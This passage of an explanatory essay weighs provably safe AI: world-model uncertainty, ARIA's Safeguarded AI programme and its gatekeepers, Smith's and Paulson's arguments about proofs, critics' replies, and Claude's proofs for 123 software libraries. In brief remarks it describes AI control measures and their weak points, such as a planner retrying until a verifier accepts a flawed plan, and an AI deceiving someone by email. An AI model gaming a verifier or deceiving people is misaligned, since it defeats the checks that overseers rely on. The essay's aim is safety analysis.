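| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

### If the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be uncertain, and they want the guarantee to reflect this. The verifier can use several weighted models at once, as Nguyen and colleagues did with uncertain preconditions, or a conservative model like the one for the water tank. They also offer a simple calculation. Suppose a plan takes *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the plan is provably safe in the model, it is safe in the world with probability at least

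(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step of a 1,000-step plan has an independent one in 1,000 chance of error, the chance that the whole plan is correct is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the error rate per step has to be about one in 100,000.

Somebody has to estimate ε, because no proof can supply it. The right value may also depend on who chooses the plan. An engineer might estimate it from a year of ordinary deliveries, during which workers rarely found a cabinet locked. But that estimate may be too low for a planner that keeps proposing plans until the verifier accepts one, because retrying makes mistakes in the model more dangerous, as it does with bugs in a validator.

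People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring a proof that covers all of them. Suppose a colleague shares the storeroom. If she may move any container at any time, she can always put the acid beside the base, so no plan can be proved safe. If we add the assumption that she leaves the containers alone while the worker is busy, plan P can be proved safe, but the proof holds only if she does leave them alone.

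Some people object that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI would itself need an accurate model to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI only has to predict whether its own plan will work, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful side effect. People may also be unable to read the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down.

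### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme running from 2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's revised plan, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes how its aims have changed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect.

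AI then advanced faster than ARIA had expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its general toolkit instead. The toolkit is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA moved £18 million into the toolkit and cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme.

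ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious concession, because if anyone can obtain such a system, the only people restrained are those who choose to use a gatekeeper.

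Ammann has since taken over as director from David Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theoretical work, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, and continuing funding for cybersecurity teams. The team on an earlier project to model pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For now, the programme is concentrating on software, where world models are easiest to write, so it may end without testing the boldest part of the proposal.

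### Smith's argument

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that a proof could never give the assurance people wanted from it. He was worried about computers that control nuclear weapons, but his argument applies to any system that acts on the basis of a model. It has four premises:

1. A proof of correctness shows that a program satisfies a specification, and people write both in terms of a model.
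2. Every model is partial, meaning that it leaves things out.
3. Actions take place in the whole world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
4. No theory establishes whether a model fits the world.

He concludes that a program with a proof may still fail to do what people intend.

Smith illustrates the first premise with a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, although its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Each version satisfies its specification, so Smith would replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency".

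Smith's example of traffic lights that use metal detectors to sense cars illustrates the next two premises. A bicycle contains too little iron to set off the detectors. The model of traffic has no bicycles in it, but the cyclist still has to wait at the real junction. Smith thinks a model must leave things out to be useful, but problems arise when it omits something relevant, as the warning system at Thule omitted the moon.

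The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Model theory, a branch of logic, relates formulas to models but doesn't cover whether those models fit the world. Simulations can't establish that either, because they run inside a model. Level 4 of the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues requires a proof that the world model agrees with physics, but such a proof connects the model to a more detailed one, which people trust because of experiments.

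Smith's argument therefore shows that a proof is never enough by itself, but not that systems with proofs usually fail or that people can't gather good evidence for a model.

### Newton was wrong too

Engineers design bridges with imperfect models, and most of those bridges stay up. Lawrence Paulson, who created the theorem prover Isabelle, makes a similar argument against the philosopher James Fetzer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). In 1988, Fetzer claimed that verifying programs was impossible in principle, because proofs concern abstract objects and a running program is a physical thing in a computer's memory. Paulson answers that physicists have proved theorems about models of the real world since Newton. Newton's laws don't work for electrons or black holes, but they are accurate enough to land a man on the moon.

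Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would stop testing a program after proving it correct. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof, still test code assumed to be correct in the proof, configurations the proof doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. They also test whether the kernel's programming interface is what they intended, which can reveal a mistake in the specification.

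This refutes the idea that a partial model is useless, but Smith never claimed that. He thought people rightly trust programs that have long worked in real use, with a proof as "added insurance". He and Paulson both want testing as well as proof. Smith worried about systems that nobody can test in real use, such as a defence against a full nuclear attack.

Whether Paulson's reply helps with advanced AI depends on how much experience people can gather before a mistake becomes catastrophic. People trust Newton's laws because the laws have predicted events accurately for centuries, and physicists now know where they break down. A world model for a powerful AI would be new, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect such an AI to create unprecedented situations. A good record in familiar situations would therefore be weak evidence that the model will work in new ones.

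### Hatfield-Dodds, Dickson and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing program Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some advocates of formal verification promise too much, though he supports it as one method among several. Andrew Dickson has argued at greater length against expecting strong guarantees in the near future. Ammann has replied to both.

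Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The supporters largely accept this. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, doesn't expect proofs about the inner workings of such models to be practical. He wants the AI to submit each solution with a proof, which a simple gatekeeper checks before the solution is carried out. Soteria, which proves an agent's plan before the first tool call, already does something similar on a small scale.

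Hatfield-Dodds also objects that using a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed specific dangers and worked out whether each could occur. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50. A monitor can then check readings against the model and switch to a backup system if one contradicts it.

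A guarantee holds only if the model fits the world, and a monitor tests whether it does, as with the water tank in ModelPlex. Hatfield-Dodds objects that planning for a monitor makes no sense if there really is a guarantee. His objection is fairer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which leaves out the condition that the model must fit.

Dickson's strongest evidence is what engineers have achieved so far. They formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be so valuable that we would already have some if they were practical.

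Ammann answers that formal modelling has taken a lot of skilled labour, which AI can reduce. She also asks for less than Dickson supposes. A verifier might show only that, for the next two steps, the system stays in a state from which a simpler backup controller can bring it to safety, and then repeat the check as the system runs. That seems achievable where such a backup exists, but it guarantees much less than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong.

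The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood Omohundro and Max Tegmark to want a proof that each product is safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

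Omohundro replies that he meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make no others. Ammann suggests testing whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Her test would not require simulating a whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that it is too hard at present. Omohundro's proposal is more convincing because it would require a proof only about a machine that people design and leave the biology to the board. Ammann's test would also miss toxins, which can do harm without a virus.

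Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that a model with ranges of values doesn't need exact measurements. The branching storeroom plan supports her point because it is safe wherever the third container starts. However, this holds only if somebody knows that there is a third container.

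Finally, some supporters hope to use AI only as a tool that delivers verified solutions. Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary machine learning to outperform such tools at many tasks, and notes that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro responds by proposing to protect infrastructure so that even a powerful AI can't misuse it. That could work for a DNA machine with a gatekeeper, but it wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving someone by email.

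### Power grids and conversations

Critics and supporters disagree less about where the method fits. Ammann recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't grow unpredictably, such as controlling electrical grids. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Smith made a similar distinction in 1985, observing that a phone company can model the connections between telephones but not the conversations. He had more hope for "systematic domains" with clearly defined objects and relationships, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving aircraft, than for negotiations or teaching.

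For a chatbot, the specification is as difficult to write as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

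Self-driving cars fall between the two. Engineers understand brakes and tyres well, but they can't predict everything that people on the road will do. Many developers now train a neural network to predict what happens around the car, and call this a world model too. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why good predictions are not enough. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a journey. The engineer also needs to know whether the assumptions behind the car's safety tests still hold, and the network often doesn't include those assumptions.

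Some of the dangers people fear most from advanced AI, such as manipulation, arise in conversation. But Ammann argues for working on secure infrastructure because it would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI could do.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In software, proofs now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, verifying seL4 took 20 person-years.

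The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Software converted these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude then proved that the programs exit normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

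The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

Dickson had doubted that AI would help formal verification much before it was too late. For proofs about software, it clearly has helped. But his doubts were mainly about models of the physical world, and the project didn't need any. Even for software, the guarantee has limits:

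| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The program exits normally | Whether its output is right |
| 239 entry points | Functions that these tests never call |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Test programs that do one thing at a time | Programs that run several tasks at once |
| Compiled code for RISC-V processors | The same library on other processors |
| Formal models of the processor and of Linux | Whether the real ones behave as modelled |

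The first row matters most to anyone who relies on the libraries. A program that reads delivery notes could pass even if it reported every acid as water, as long as it never crashed.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, favors proving properties of compiled code, because then nobody has to trust the compiler. But people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux, which he considers a lot to trust. He wants people to name the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified". When proofs took years, other experts examined what the theorems meant. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which strains this kind of review.

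The project could produce specifications with little effort because programmers had already written the tests, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. Published standards can also serve as specifications, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the written standard. No comparable standard exists for what counts as manipulating a person.

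Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and her programme is funding tools that help people examine these.
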